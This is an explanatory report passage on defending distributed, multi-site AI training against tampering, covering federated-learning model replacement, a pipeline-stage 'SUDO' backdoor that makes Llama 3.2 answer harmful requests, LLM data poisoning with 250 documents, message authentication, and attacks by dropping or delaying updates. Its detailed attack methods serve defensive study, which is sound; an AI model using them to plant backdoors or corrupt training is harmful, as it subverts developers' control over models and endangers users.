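Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters and a next-word predictor with 10 million. One backdoor made the classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. Another made the word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Both attacks used a scaling factor of 100. A single malicious update immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100 percent without reducing accuracy on the main task. They also planted ten word backdoors with one update.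 Each worked at least 90 percent of the time, and main-task accuracy fell by less than 1 percent.

An update 100 times too long is easy to spot, at least when the server can look at individual updates. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic in practice because it involves such large changes and assumes a stronger attacker. This objection is fair for a system with thousands of phones but much weaker for a few data centers, because with four sites the attacker scales the update by a factor of only 4.

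If a server rejects any update more than three times the usual length, an attacker who knows the limit can scale their update up to it. When $X - \theta$ is itself of the usual length, this moves the shared model 3 percent of the way to $X$ in one round with 100 participants, and 75 percent of the way with four. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that scaling factors well below $n$ still gave high backdoor accuracy, so 75 percent may be enough for a backdoor, and the attacker can send another update in the next round. If the limit were lowered far enough, the server would also reject updates from honest sites, because those vary in length.

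Outer momentum makes scaling even less necessary, because it keeps applying an error in later rounds. With four sites and $\beta = 0.9$, an unscaled malicious update moves the shared weights by $0.475\,\alpha\,(X-\theta)$ in its own round and by $2.5\,\alpha\,(X-\theta)$ in total, if later training doesn't counteract it. For $\alpha$ near 1, the total movement is more than a full replacement, even though the update has a normal length. Scaling has less effect on most of the model in Decoupled DiLoCo, because the syncer averages the lengths and directions of updates separately.

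Clipping individual updates and adding random noise can weaken the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this defense with 1,000 participants per round, and the backdoor still worked for some trigger sentences when 5 percent of the participants were malicious. Clipping limits tight enough to stop the backdoor made the model much worse at its main task. In a run with four sites, one malicious site is 25 percent of the participants.

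### Why some backdoors fade and others last

After the attack, the honest sites keep training. Their data doesn't contain the trigger, so their gradients do little to directly strengthen or weaken the hidden behavior. But the weights that produce it usually affect other behavior too, so honest training still changes them. These changes can gradually erase the backdoor, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

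In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, how long a backdoor lasted depended strongly on when it was planted, and also on its trigger. Backdoors planted in the first rounds, when honest updates were large and all pushed the model toward the same common patterns, soon faded. Those planted in the last tenth of training tended to last a long time. A backdoor triggered by a common opening phrase ("like driving", completed with "Jeep") faded faster than most, probably because the phrase also appeared in honest participants' text, but it still worked more than 20 rounds later.

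Part of this durability may come from the model's design. Word embeddings made up 94 percent of the predictor's weights, and each participant changed only the embeddings of words in their own text, so honest participants rarely changed the weights that a rare trigger depended on. In a large language model, embeddings are a much smaller share of the weights, and every batch changes nearly all the rest.

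*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a larger model. The researchers took a half-trained language model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it on poisoned text until a trigger made it switch from English to German nearly every time. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor weakened slowly. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier batches, even though every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first. They compared only three mixtures and drew no rule from them, but the result does mean that a test made just after an attack is a poor guide to whether the backdoor will last.

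### A backdoor through one pipeline stage

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model without going through an average. They used pipeline parallelism, which splits a model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages. Each machine holds one stage and passes its results to the next. In this case there were four stages of four layers each. The attacker held only the second stage and saw neither the text going into the model nor the text coming out.

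The attack had two parts:

1. Before the shared training began, the attacker took the same public starting model and trained only the second stage, keeping the others fixed. The examples taught the model to answer harmful requests if they ended with the word "SUDO" and to refuse them otherwise. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones gave a vector $b$ that carried the backdoor.
2. The participants then fine-tuned the model on questions about finance for 750 steps. Every 25 steps the attacker added $b/10$ to the second stage, until the whole of $b$ was in at step 250.

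A separate safety classifier rated the finished model's answers to harmful requests as safe 80 percent of the time without the trigger and 6 percent of the time with it. Honest fine-tuning on finance also made about 20 percent of answers unsafe, so the attack did not cause the unsafe answers that appeared without the trigger. The loss on held-out finance questions was almost the same as in a run with no attack.

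The researchers then gave the model 500 steps of safety training, and the trigger still worked on more than 60 percent of harmful requests. This training was fairly gentle, with a learning rate one-tenth of that used for fine-tuning, and a developer might do much more. They also tried adding all of $b$ at the start. *Backdoor in the Middle*, an account from Gensyn, where some of the researchers work, reports that this caused a huge spike in the loss and that the later safety training erased the backdoor. Adding $b$ gradually was clearly less noticeable. It's less certain that it made the backdoor harder to remove, because the version added at the start also went through 250 more steps of honest training before safety training began.

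A company would normally keep a pipeline inside one site, because the stages exchange results at every step. But an attacker could also add the same vector to an update that is averaged across sites. With four sites and a plain outer step with $\alpha = 1$, adding $0.4\,b$ to one site's update shifts the shared weights by $b/10$. This would be harder in pretraining, because the weights keep moving and the attacker would need fresh copies of them. Fine-tuning changes a finished model only slightly, so a vector computed in advance stays useful. Ersoy and colleagues did not test any defense designed for pipelines, such as SENTINEL, which a later section covers.

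### Changing updates or poisoning the data?

An attacker who can only supply training data has less freedom than one who can alter gradients. An altered gradient can be any vector with $d$ entries, but a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 numbers and affects the model only through the gradient it produces. To measure how much this matters, Bouaziz and colleagues used an optimizer to search for pictures whose gradients came as close as possible to each malicious gradient, then put those pictures into the training data.

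The best of these attacks, which imitated the gradient attack "A Little Is Enough" (explained in a later section), ruined training in three of four runs with plain gradient descent and 1 percent poisoned pictures. With Adam, it never did. Accuracy hardly changed at 1 percent, and the best accuracy at 20 percent was still 61 to 63 percent, though reaching it took up to 34 passes through the data instead of 4. By contrast, at 1 percent, altered gradients had reduced the same kind of model to guessing. The experiment also let the data poisoner make new pictures at every step with full knowledge of the current weights. An attacker can't do this by publishing poisoned text on the web and waiting for a developer to collect it.

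The difference in power matters less for planting a backdoor, because a small amount of poisoned data can be enough. The 250-document result that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. They pretrained 72 language models of several sizes on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, and the backdoor succeeded if the model wrote gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

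This result also applies to altered updates, because the gradient of a batch is an average over the texts in it. If an attacker computes the gradient of one poisoned document and adds it to a site's update, with the weight that one document has in the batch, the effect is about the same as putting the document into the site's data. So an attacker on the traffic can do anything that 250 poisoned documents can do, and no data filter will stop them. Computing those gradients takes about 0.00016 percent of the run's computation, though the attacker needs the current weights each time. Each update changes by at most a few documents' worth, far too little for a check on the update's length to detect.

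Spreading the change over more training steps may even help the attacker. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned samples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behavior. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data before it learns.

The backdoors in these experiments were simple. Anthropic describes the behaviors as low-stakes, and a model is probably much easier to teach to produce gibberish than, say, to write insecure code only for certain customers. Souly and colleagues got similar results with a more harmful backdoor, in which a trigger made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with dangerous requests. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. However, they inserted this backdoor during fine-tuning and did no further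 training afterward.

None of these experiments planted a backdoor in a frontier model during pretraining, and those that altered updates used much smaller models than those that altered data. Model replacement worked on models of at most 10 million parameters. Ersoy and colleagues changed the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning. Gorbunov and colleagues altered gradients while pretraining ALBERT-large, a language model with only about 18 million parameters, but they were trying to damage it rather than plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues reached 13 billion parameters with poisoned documents. They argue that the same should hold for larger models because the number of documents needed stayed constant over a twentyfold range of model sizes.

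A frontier model would also go through long post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In one earlier study, gibberish backdoors from pretraining survived instruction and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the larger models were trained on much less text than is usual for their size. In another, backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after pretraining.

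## What does message authentication guarantee, and where should it be applied?

An authentication tag prevents the receiver from accepting a message that an attacker altered on the path between sites. A valid tag shows that someone with the secret key produced exactly this message, and a counter in the message lets the receiver reject old copies. Neither the tag nor the counter shows whether the numbers in the message are correct. Engineers also have to choose which machines create and check the tags, because an attacker inside any machine that holds the key can forge them.

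### How a tag works

Most fast networks use AES-GCM, which encrypts a message and makes its tag in one pass. AES is a cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key, and GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) applies it to longer messages. GMAC is the same method without the encryption. For one packet of an update, the steps are:

1. The sender and receiver already share a secret key $K$, often 256 bits long.
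2. The sender raises its packet counter by one and builds a nonce $N$ from it. A nonce is a number that nobody may use twice with the same key.
3. The sender encrypts the contents. Headers that network devices have to read stay readable, but the tag covers them too.
4. The sender cuts the headers, the encrypted contents and their lengths into 16-byte blocks $X_1, \dots, X_m$ and computes the tag $T$ from them.
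5. The receiver computes the tag again from what arrived. If the two tags differ, it throws the packet away.
6. If they match, the receiver checks that it hasn't seen the counter before, and then uses the contents.

The tag in step 4 is a polynomial plus a one-time mask:

$$T = X_1H^m + X_2H^{m-1} + \dots + X_mH + S_N$$

The sender computes $H$ by running AES with the key $K$ on a block of zeros, and $S_N$ by running it on the nonce, so nobody without $K$ knows either value. The additions and multiplications take place in a finite field, a number system in which every result fits into 16 bytes.

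A toy version that uses remainders after division by 101 shows why this works. Let the message be 3 and 5, with $H = 7$ and $S_N = 30$. Then $3 \times 49 + 5 \times 7 + 30 = 212$, and the tag is the remainder, 10. An attacker who changes the 5 to a 6 has to raise the tag by $H$, but doesn't know $H$. At full size, a 4,096-byte packet has about 260 blocks, and a forged packet passes the check with a probability of about 1 in $2^{120}$.

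Reusing a nonce ruins this protection. If the sender also tags the message 3 and 6 with the same mask, the tags are 10 and 17, and their difference is $H$. The attacker can then alter any packet sent under that key and correct its tag. (In the real scheme they have to find the roots of a longer polynomial, which is easy.)

An ordinary checksum uses no secret. Ethernet's 32-bit cyclic redundancy check misses only about one in 4 billion random errors, which is good enough for noise on a cable. But it is linear, so flipping a particular set of bits in a message always flips the same bits of the checksum. An attacker who alters a message this way can therefore correct the checksum without reading the rest of the message.

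### Hop by hop or end to end?

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark describe a network that checked every packet on each hop between gateway computers. Programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable. But one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes while copying data between buffers. The error happened between two checks, so neither detected it. The source code of an operating system passed through that gateway many times, and its owners had to repair it by hand from old printouts.

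Saltzer, Reed and Clark concluded that only the programs at the two ends can fully guarantee that data arrived intact. Checks along the way can still help, mainly by improving performance. Their argument applies even more strongly to tampering, because a hostile gateway can choose which bytes to change, whereas the gateway in their example corrupted data by accident.

MACsec (IEEE 802.1AE) protects Ethernet links hop by hop. If a company leases fiber and runs MACsec between the border routers of two sites, a single hop may cover 1,000 kilometers, and the carrier's amplifiers hold no keys. An attacker then has to get into a border router or a switch behind it.

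IPsec protects internet packets. Two gateways can run it on behalf of whole sites, which leaves the traffic unprotected between each gateway and its servers, or two servers can run it directly with each other. PSP, which Google published in 2022, is a leaner protocol for protecting traffic directly between servers. The receiving network card can recompute each key from a master key and an identifier in the packet, so it doesn't have to store millions of keys.

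Training software can also tag a whole update before passing it to the network card, and the receiving software can check the tag before using the update. This option is the closest to what Saltzer, Reed and Clark recommend. It also detects changes made by a compromised network card, unless the card can write to the server's memory.

| Protection | Devices that make and check tags | Compromised devices that can forge updates | Extra bytes per 4,096-byte packet |
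|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Neighboring network devices | Any switch or router that ends a hop | 24–32 (0.6–0.8%) |
| IPsec between gateways | The two gateways | Either gateway, or any switch behind it | 54–77 (1.3–1.9%) |
| IPsec between servers | The servers or their cards | Only those servers and cards | 34–37 (0.8–0.9%) |
| PSP | Network cards | Those cards and their servers | 40 (1.0%) |
| Ultra Ethernet transport | Network cards | Any card that holds the shared key | 24 plus identifiers (0.6% or more) |
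| Tag on a whole update | Training software | The servers at the ends | Almost none |

Companies can combine MACsec on the long fiber with an end-to-end authentication tag inside it. The tag detects tampering at the switches and routers. MACsec also hides the addresses in each packet, so someone tapping the cable can't pick out one site's messages to delay.

### Writing straight into another machine's memory

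Inside a data center, training traffic mostly travels by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes incoming data straight into the memory of a server or GPU without involving the processor. Companies are now starting to use RDMA between sites as well. Cisco describes tests over up to hundreds of kilometers and says distance reduces RDMA performance more than any other single factor.

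With RDMA, the network card needs to check the authentication tag before it writes anything to memory. Each RDMA write request contains the memory address where the data should go, and a forged request can specify a different address from the one where the training software expects an update, perhaps one that holds weights or optimizer state. The software could check a tag on the buffer where it expects the update, but the forged data would already have been written elsewhere.

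Ordinary RDMA cards make no such check. To write to memory, a sender needs a connection number, a packet sequence number, an address and a 32-bit memory key, all of which travel unencrypted, so anyone on the path can read them. In *ReDMArk* (2021), Benjamin Rothenberger and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that an attacker elsewhere in the network can often guess them. The sequence number has 24 bits, or about 17 million possible values, which is few enough to try them all, and some cards assigned memory keys in a predictable order. With the right values, the researchers could inject packets that read or changed another machine's memory.

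Mostly the same researchers had already proposed a fix, sRDMA (2020), in which the network card checks a tag made with a shared secret key before accessing memory. They built it on programmable network cards.

Both projects influenced the optional security layer of Ultra Ethernet, an open standard for AI networks that more than 100 companies have joined. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025) describe this layer in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*. It treats switches as untrusted and uses AES-GCM by default, with a 256-bit key and a 16-byte authentication tag. Every packet carries a 48-bit packet counter and a 16-bit number identifying the current membership period. The tag covers the transport headers, the contents and the IP address.

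All members of a "secure domain" share one key, which is the weakness for multi-site training. The cards can derive a separate key for each sender, but they derive it from the shared key and the sender's address, so any member can derive every other member's key. An attacker who extracts the key from one site's card could forge updates from every other site. To prevent this, a company could set up a separate domain for each pair of sites, which takes 10 domains for five sites.

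Hoefler and colleagues also note that the security layer doesn't cover what happens between the card and the server's memory. They expect operators to pair it with TDISP, a standard that lets a protected program verify a device before giving it access to memory. They designed Ultra Ethernet mainly for links of 10 to 150 meters, and longer links make connections slower to set up. Setting up a secure connection can require an extra round trip, which takes microseconds inside a building and at least 10 milliseconds over 1,000 kilometers. Even the longer delay hardly matters, because a connection can carry 2 billion packets, or about 8 terabytes in packets of 4,096 bytes, before it has to close and reopen.

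MRC, a newer protocol, puts more emphasis on speed and on surviving failures. OpenAI developed it with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA and runs it on its largest GB200 supercomputers. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), MRC extends RDMA over Ethernet and spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths, and every packet includes its final memory address. The announcement mentions neither encryption nor authentication, though OpenAI's networks may still use them. A company might reasonably rely on physical security inside one building, but that choice would be much harder to defend on fiber between cities.

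Many network cards already have the necessary hardware. NVIDIA's ConnectX-7, for example, can run AES-GCM for MACsec and IPsec on the card itself. Most companies therefore only need to turn the feature on and manage the keys to protect these links.

### Switches that change packets on purpose

An end-to-end tag fails if anything along the path changes the data it covers, and modern networks change packets for good reasons. In MRC, each switch removes its own identifier from the destination address, so a tag computed over the original address would no longer match. Congested switches also cut off a packet's contents and forward only the header, so that the receiver can quickly request the packet again. Ultra Ethernet also allows this trimming, and its tag doesn't cover trimming or congestion marks. A hostile switch can therefore slow traffic by faking congestion, but it can't change the numbers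 in an update.

Some switches, including NVIDIA switches with a feature called SHARP, cause a bigger conflict because they add up gradients in transit and send only the total onward. The senders never have that total, so they can't tag it. Engineers have three ways to deal with this.

Operators can trust the switch with the keys. It then checks the incoming gradients, adds them up and tags the result itself. This keeps the full speed of aggregating in the switch, but authentication is only hop-by-hop, so an attacker who controls the switch can choose any total.

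Message authentication can also prevent switches from adding gradients. In a ring all-reduce among thousands of GPUs in one building, each GPU sends nearly twice the gradient's size, and having a switch do the adding cuts this to the gradient's size. The saving is much smaller between sites. In a ring of four sites, each sends 1.5 times the gradient's size. With two sites, each sends just the gradient's size, the same as with a switch, so a company with two sites loses no bandwidth by keeping switches from adding gradients on the long link.

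The third way is to use encryption and tags that still work after addition. HEAR, a 2023 design from ETH Zurich, encrypts numbers so that a switch can add them but can't read them. In the simplest version of this idea, site $i$ masks its gradient entry $x_i$ by adding a secret pseudorandom number $r_i$, then sends the result. The switch adds up what it receives, and the receivers, who can compute all the masks from a shared key, subtract $\sum r_i$. But masks alone don't stop tampering, because a switch that adds $e$ to the masked total also adds $e$ to the decoded one.

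A tag can survive addition as well. Suppose the sites share a secret multiplier $a$ and each has a fresh secret mask $b_i$ for every round. Site $i$ sends $t_i = a x_i + b_i$ along with its number, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime $p$. The switch adds the numbers and the tags separately, and the receivers check that

$$\sum_i t_i = a\sum_i x_i + \sum_i b_i$$

To go undetected, a switch that changes the total by $e$ must also change the tag total by $ae$. It doesn't know $a$, so its chance of guessing right is 1 in $p$. If it leaves out a site or counts one twice, the masks no longer add up to the right total. One tag can cover a whole packet if each number in the packet has its own secret multiplier.

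This approach has several drawbacks. The check needs exact arithmetic, so the sites have to send gradients as integers instead of the usual floating-point numbers. The switch has to do extra arithmetic for the tags. All the senders hold $a$, so an attacker who controls both a server and the switch can forge totals. The receivers get only the sum, so they can't use any robust aggregation rule that needs each update separately.

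For a few sites, the most practical arrangement is to let trusted switches add gradients inside each site and to use end-to-end authentication tags on the long links between sites. A hostile switch can still corrupt its own site's total, but not the update from any other site.

### What authentication costs

PSP adds 40 bytes to a 4,096-byte packet, or about 1 percent. A gradient for 12 billion parameters fills 5.9 million such packets, so PSP adds 234 megabytes in total. At 5 Gbps, this adds 0.4 seconds to a 38-second transfer. For a trillion parameters, it adds 31 seconds to a 53-minute transfer.

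The added delay is even less of a problem. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometers of fiber. A card can't finish checking a tag until the whole packet has arrived, which takes 0.08 microseconds at 400 Gbps, and the arithmetic takes a little longer. Even if making the tag and checking it each took a microsecond, the delay would grow by only 0.04 percent.

The computing power needed to authenticate traffic at the link's full speed depends on how the sites train. A modern processor core can run AES-GCM on very roughly 4 gigabytes a second, or 32 Gbps. A sixth of one core would have been enough for the slow links of Google's 12-billion-parameter run. A 400-Gbps link would occupy about 13 cores, which is why network cards have dedicated circuits for AES-GCM. The 6-million-Gbps links that Epoch AI priced would need about 190,000 cores at each end, or 7,500 network cards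 running at 800 Gbps. A company building links that size would have to buy the cards anyway.

Keys also have to be replaced regularly, because AES-GCM becomes less secure as more packets are sent under one key. Hoefler and colleagues give limits between $2^{27}$ and $2^{34.5}$ packets, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. At 4,096 bytes per packet, the strictest limit allows 550 gigabytes per key. A network card sending at 400 Gbps reaches that in 11 seconds, and sending one gradient for a trillion parameters would take more than three keys. Under the loosest limit, a key lasts about half an hour at the same speed. Automatic key changes are therefore essential on fast links. Ultra Ethernet's receivers keep several keys at once so that traffic doesn't stop during a change.

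### Where the keys come from

Two machines that have never shared a secret can create one over an open network. In the common elliptic-curve method, each machine picks a secret number and sends the other a public value computed from it. Each then combines its own secret number with the other's public value, and both get the same result. An eavesdropper who sees only the public values can't feasibly compute that result, which the machines turn into AES keys.

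This key exchange alone doesn't verify the identity of the machine at the other end. So each machine also has a long-term private key, which it uses to sign the exchange, and a certificate from the company's own certificate authority that ties the matching public key to that machine. The AES tags are therefore only as secure as the key exchange and the digital signature.

A company with a few sites could avoid both by delivering secret keys by hand. Five sites need only 10 keys, one for each pair. But someone has to deliver new keys whenever the old ones wear out or a site is broken into, and a thief who copies a key can decrypt any recorded traffic that was encrypted with it. MeriTalk reports that a US defense department memo sets deadlines for phasing out such keys. The memo also bars quantum key distribution, which uses the physics of light to share keys, unless a unit gets an exception.

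Large networks usually manage keys through a central key store. In Ultra Ethernet, a management entity chooses each domain's members, gives them the domain's key, and changes that key.

### The cryptography news of late 2026

On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses public-key methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some systems in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name any algorithms.

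The best clue is the agency's list of algorithms to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Valsorda notes that the list includes the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, an older public-key method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Valsorda concludes that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA and a larger curve, P-384, may serve as stopgaps. Steve Bellovin reaches a similar view in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), and takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring.

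Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, at first told people to assume that the problem affected RSA too. Shostack (2026) writes in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince later retreated to "follow the NSA guidelines".

The replacements appear sound. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, chiefly ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Anthropic had published a separate result that weakens the mathematics behind both but said there was no practical break. Valsorda calls that result completely theoretical.

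None of this news points to a problem with AES-GCM tags, because the algorithms on the agency's list are all public-key ones. The NIST report *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a move to new signatures and new ways of establishing keys.

Researchers have made some progress against AES itself, but very little of it matters in practice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a version of AES-128 cut from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. The attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best earlier one of its kind, but it requires the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ blocks of the attacker's choosing. Sending that many blocks would take about 27 billion years even over Epoch AI's 6-million-Gbps links. Ultra Ethernet also uses 256-bit keys by default, and AES runs 14 rounds with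 keys of that length.

The danger to training traffic comes from the way machines agree on AES keys. An attacker who records the traffic, including the public values used to agree on the key, and breaks the 256-bit curve even years later can compute the AES key and decrypt everything sent under it. In Decoupled DiLoCo the traffic includes the weights, so a recording made today could eventually give the attacker the model.

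Forging updates is harder, because the attacker has to find the key while the run is still using it. Changing keys often helps only if each new key comes from a fresh exchange. If the attacker breaks a machine's long-term signing key instead, they can impersonate that machine in new exchanges until the other sites stop accepting the key.

It is unclear how soon anyone could do this. US agencies said the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggests that this wording might describe an attack that works but is very expensive. The expense would do little to protect an AI company, because the states most likely to sabotage a training run are also best able to afford it.

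A company that owns both ends of a link can change its key exchange without waiting for anyone else. Valsorda recommends a hybrid of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both. For signatures in a company's private network, Valsorda recommends ML-DSA or, where that isn't possible, 3,072-bit RSA or P-384. Every receiver also has to stop accepting the old keys, or an attacker can keep using them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

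Hardware may take longer to update. NSA warns that the algorithms devices use to verify their own firmware can be difficult to change, and that some devices may need replacing. An attacker who can forge a firmware signature and get the firmware onto a network card controls the card that makes the authentication tags, so better keys for the traffic wouldn't help.

### Bad updates with valid tags

A sender tags whatever numbers it has, even if an attacker has changed them in memory or a faulty chip has miscalculated them. Engineers can include the round number in the data the tag covers, which ties an update to its training round but doesn't correct a bad update.

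The receiver can use authentication tags to identify which site sent a bad update, provided that each site has its own keys and sends its updates separately. Byzantine-robust aggregation rules assume that at most $f$ of the $n$ workers are Byzantine, but a single compromised server could exceed that limit if a shared key lets it send updates as any worker.

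## What harm can dropped, delayed, replayed or reordered messages do?

On an encrypted link with authentication tags, an attacker who can't forge a tag can still drop or delay messages. If the receiver doesn't check that each message is new, the attacker can also record a valid message and send it again, or deliver messages in a different order.

The harm depends on what the receiver does about a missing message. When sites exchange gradients at every step and wait for the total, an attacker can only slow the run down. Delaying one message by a second in each step turns a five-second step into a six-second one, but the final weights are the same. Decoupled DiLoCo continues without the missing message, so the run keeps its speed, but the attacker has some control over which updates shape the model.

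### Dropping selected updates

Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, showed that dropping the right updates can remove one ability from a model and leave the rest almost intact. They trained a classifier to sort encyclopedia articles from the DBPedia dataset into 14 categories. The server picked 10 of 60 clients at random for each round, and only 15 of the 60 had articles in the category under attack. Encryption hid the clients' updates, so the attacker could see only which clients took part. But the attacker also received the shared model after every round, as any client would. The attack had four steps:

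1. After each round, the attacker measured how much the model's loss had changed on sample articles from the target category.
2. They credited the change to all ten clients that had taken part.
3. After 30 rounds, they averaged these credits for each client. The clients with the largest average improvement probably held the target articles.
4. From then on, they dropped every update from the top five clients.

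Accuracy on the target category fell from 87 to 22 percent, while accuracy over all the categories fell only from 96 to 92 percent. Without encryption, the attacker could examine each client's update separately, and accuracy on the target fell to 17 percent. Dropping five clients at random did no harm in a similar test. The size of the damage is surprising, because ten of the 15 useful clients were still taking part. Severi and colleagues suspect that the model forgets a category during rounds when none of the clients that hold it take part. The attack was much weaker on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, where accuracy on the three categories they tried fell by between 1 and 8 percentage points.

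As a defense, the server ran the same calculation as the attacker and doubled the chance of picking the clients that helped most with the target category. This raised accuracy to 97 percent with encrypted traffic and 96 percent without. Both are above the original 87 percent because the defense also helps with categories that few clients hold.

Little of this applies to a company with four sites that all take part in every round. If engineers have shuffled the data so that each site has a similar mix, cutting off one site removes a quarter of the computing power but doesn't remove any topic from the training data. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes a simulation with only two learners, in which random chip failures reduced useful computing time to 54 percent, but the 2-billion-parameter model's average text score fell only from 55.1 to 54.4.

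The danger is greater if one site holds data that the others don't have, for instance medical records that may not leave a country. The attacker then doesn't have to calculate anything and only needs to know which site to cut off. Severi and colleagues' defense wouldn't help, since no other site could supply the missing data. Where the rules allow it, the company can keep a second copy of such data at another site.

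### How much do late updates matter?

In asynchronous training, the server applies each update when it arrives. By then, other updates may have changed the weights. The staleness $\tau$ of an update is the number of model versions that have passed since the one it was computed from. If $g(\theta)$ is the gradient at weights $\theta$, the update rule is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\, g\!\left(\theta^{(t-\tau)}\right)$$

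A fresh gradient has $\tau = 0$. An attacker who delays a message increases $\tau$ without changing any of the numbers in it.

Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov (2018), in *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory*, give a simple example. Two workers minimize $f(x) = x^2/2$, whose gradient is $x$. Suppose $x$ starts at 100 and the learning rate is 0.1. Both workers compute the gradient at the start, but the attacker holds back the second worker's result. The first worker takes 50 steps, each of which shrinks $x$ by a tenth, and reaches about 0.5. Then the attacker releases the old gradient of 100, which moves $x$ by 10 to about −9.5. The workers need another 28 steps to get back to within 0.5 of the minimum.

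A longer delay wastes more work. After 500 steps $x$ is practically zero, and the old gradient moves it to −10. Ordinary training would get from 100 to 10 in about 22 steps, so the old gradient undoes the work of the other 478. Alistarh and colleagues proved that the slowdown can grow in proportion to the delay if the learning rate stays the same, but that a suitably lower learning rate limits it to roughly $\sqrt{\tau_{\max}\, n}$, where $\tau_{\max}$ is the longest delay and $n$ the number of workers. For four workers and a delay of 1,000 steps, that is about 63 instead of 1,000, leaving out constant factors. This limit holds even against an attacker who knows every random choice the workers make, but only for convex (bowl-shaped) problems, which neural network training is not.

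An experiment on a real neural network found much less harm. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of which always sent gradients from 1,000 steps earlier. The researchers' defense rejected none of these gradients, so it amounted to a plain average. The classifier reached 91.4 to 91.6 percent accuracy, compared with 91.7 percent when they used only the honest workers' gradients.

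The two results are compatible. In the example with $x^2/2$, the old gradient came from the very start, when gradients were large, and it took effect as a full step. In the experiment, each old gradient counted for only a tenth of a step. The run also lasted about 70,000 steps, so a gradient from 1,000 steps earlier probably still pointed in roughly the right direction.

Four robust rules did far worse than the plain average in the same experiment, with accuracies from 29 to 77 percent. Allen-Zhu and colleagues explain that most of these rules keep only one worker's gradient, while Zeno, the best of the four, keeps six. The worst, which takes the median of each entry, also scored only 32 percent in a test with mislabeled data, though the mislabeling did not hurt the plain average. Most of its lost accuracy therefore seems to come from the rule rather than the delay.

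An attacker who can choose which updates to delay may be able to steer the model as well as slow it down. In *Game of Threads*, Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020) report biasing an image classifier toward a label of the attacker's choice purely by controlling when the training threads ran. The attacked model gave that label to up to about 40 percent of CIFAR-10 validation images, compared with the normal 10 percent or so. Trusted execution environments, which shield a program from the rest of the computer, don't protect against this because they don't cover thread scheduling.

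An attacker on an encrypted link between sites would find this much harder. They can't see which updates favor a label, and each site's update averages over so much text that it is unlikely to strongly favor any one behavior.

### Flooding the server with updates

If a server applies every update on arrival, a worker that sends more updates has more influence. A compromised site can exploit this by sending updates as fast as the link allows. An attacker without a key can replay a valid update many times to give it more influence, unless the server rejects repeats.

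Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, propose a rule called Throttle that limits this. They divide training into rounds, and a round ends when every worker has sent at least one update. Within a round, a worker's first update gets a weight of $1/n$, its second $1/q$, its third $1/q^2$ and so on, where $q$ is a number above 1 that the operators choose. However many updates a worker sends, their weights add up to at most

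$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{q^2} + \dots = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q-1}$$

The server also limits the length of each update, since a cap on weights would be useless if a single update could be arbitrarily long.

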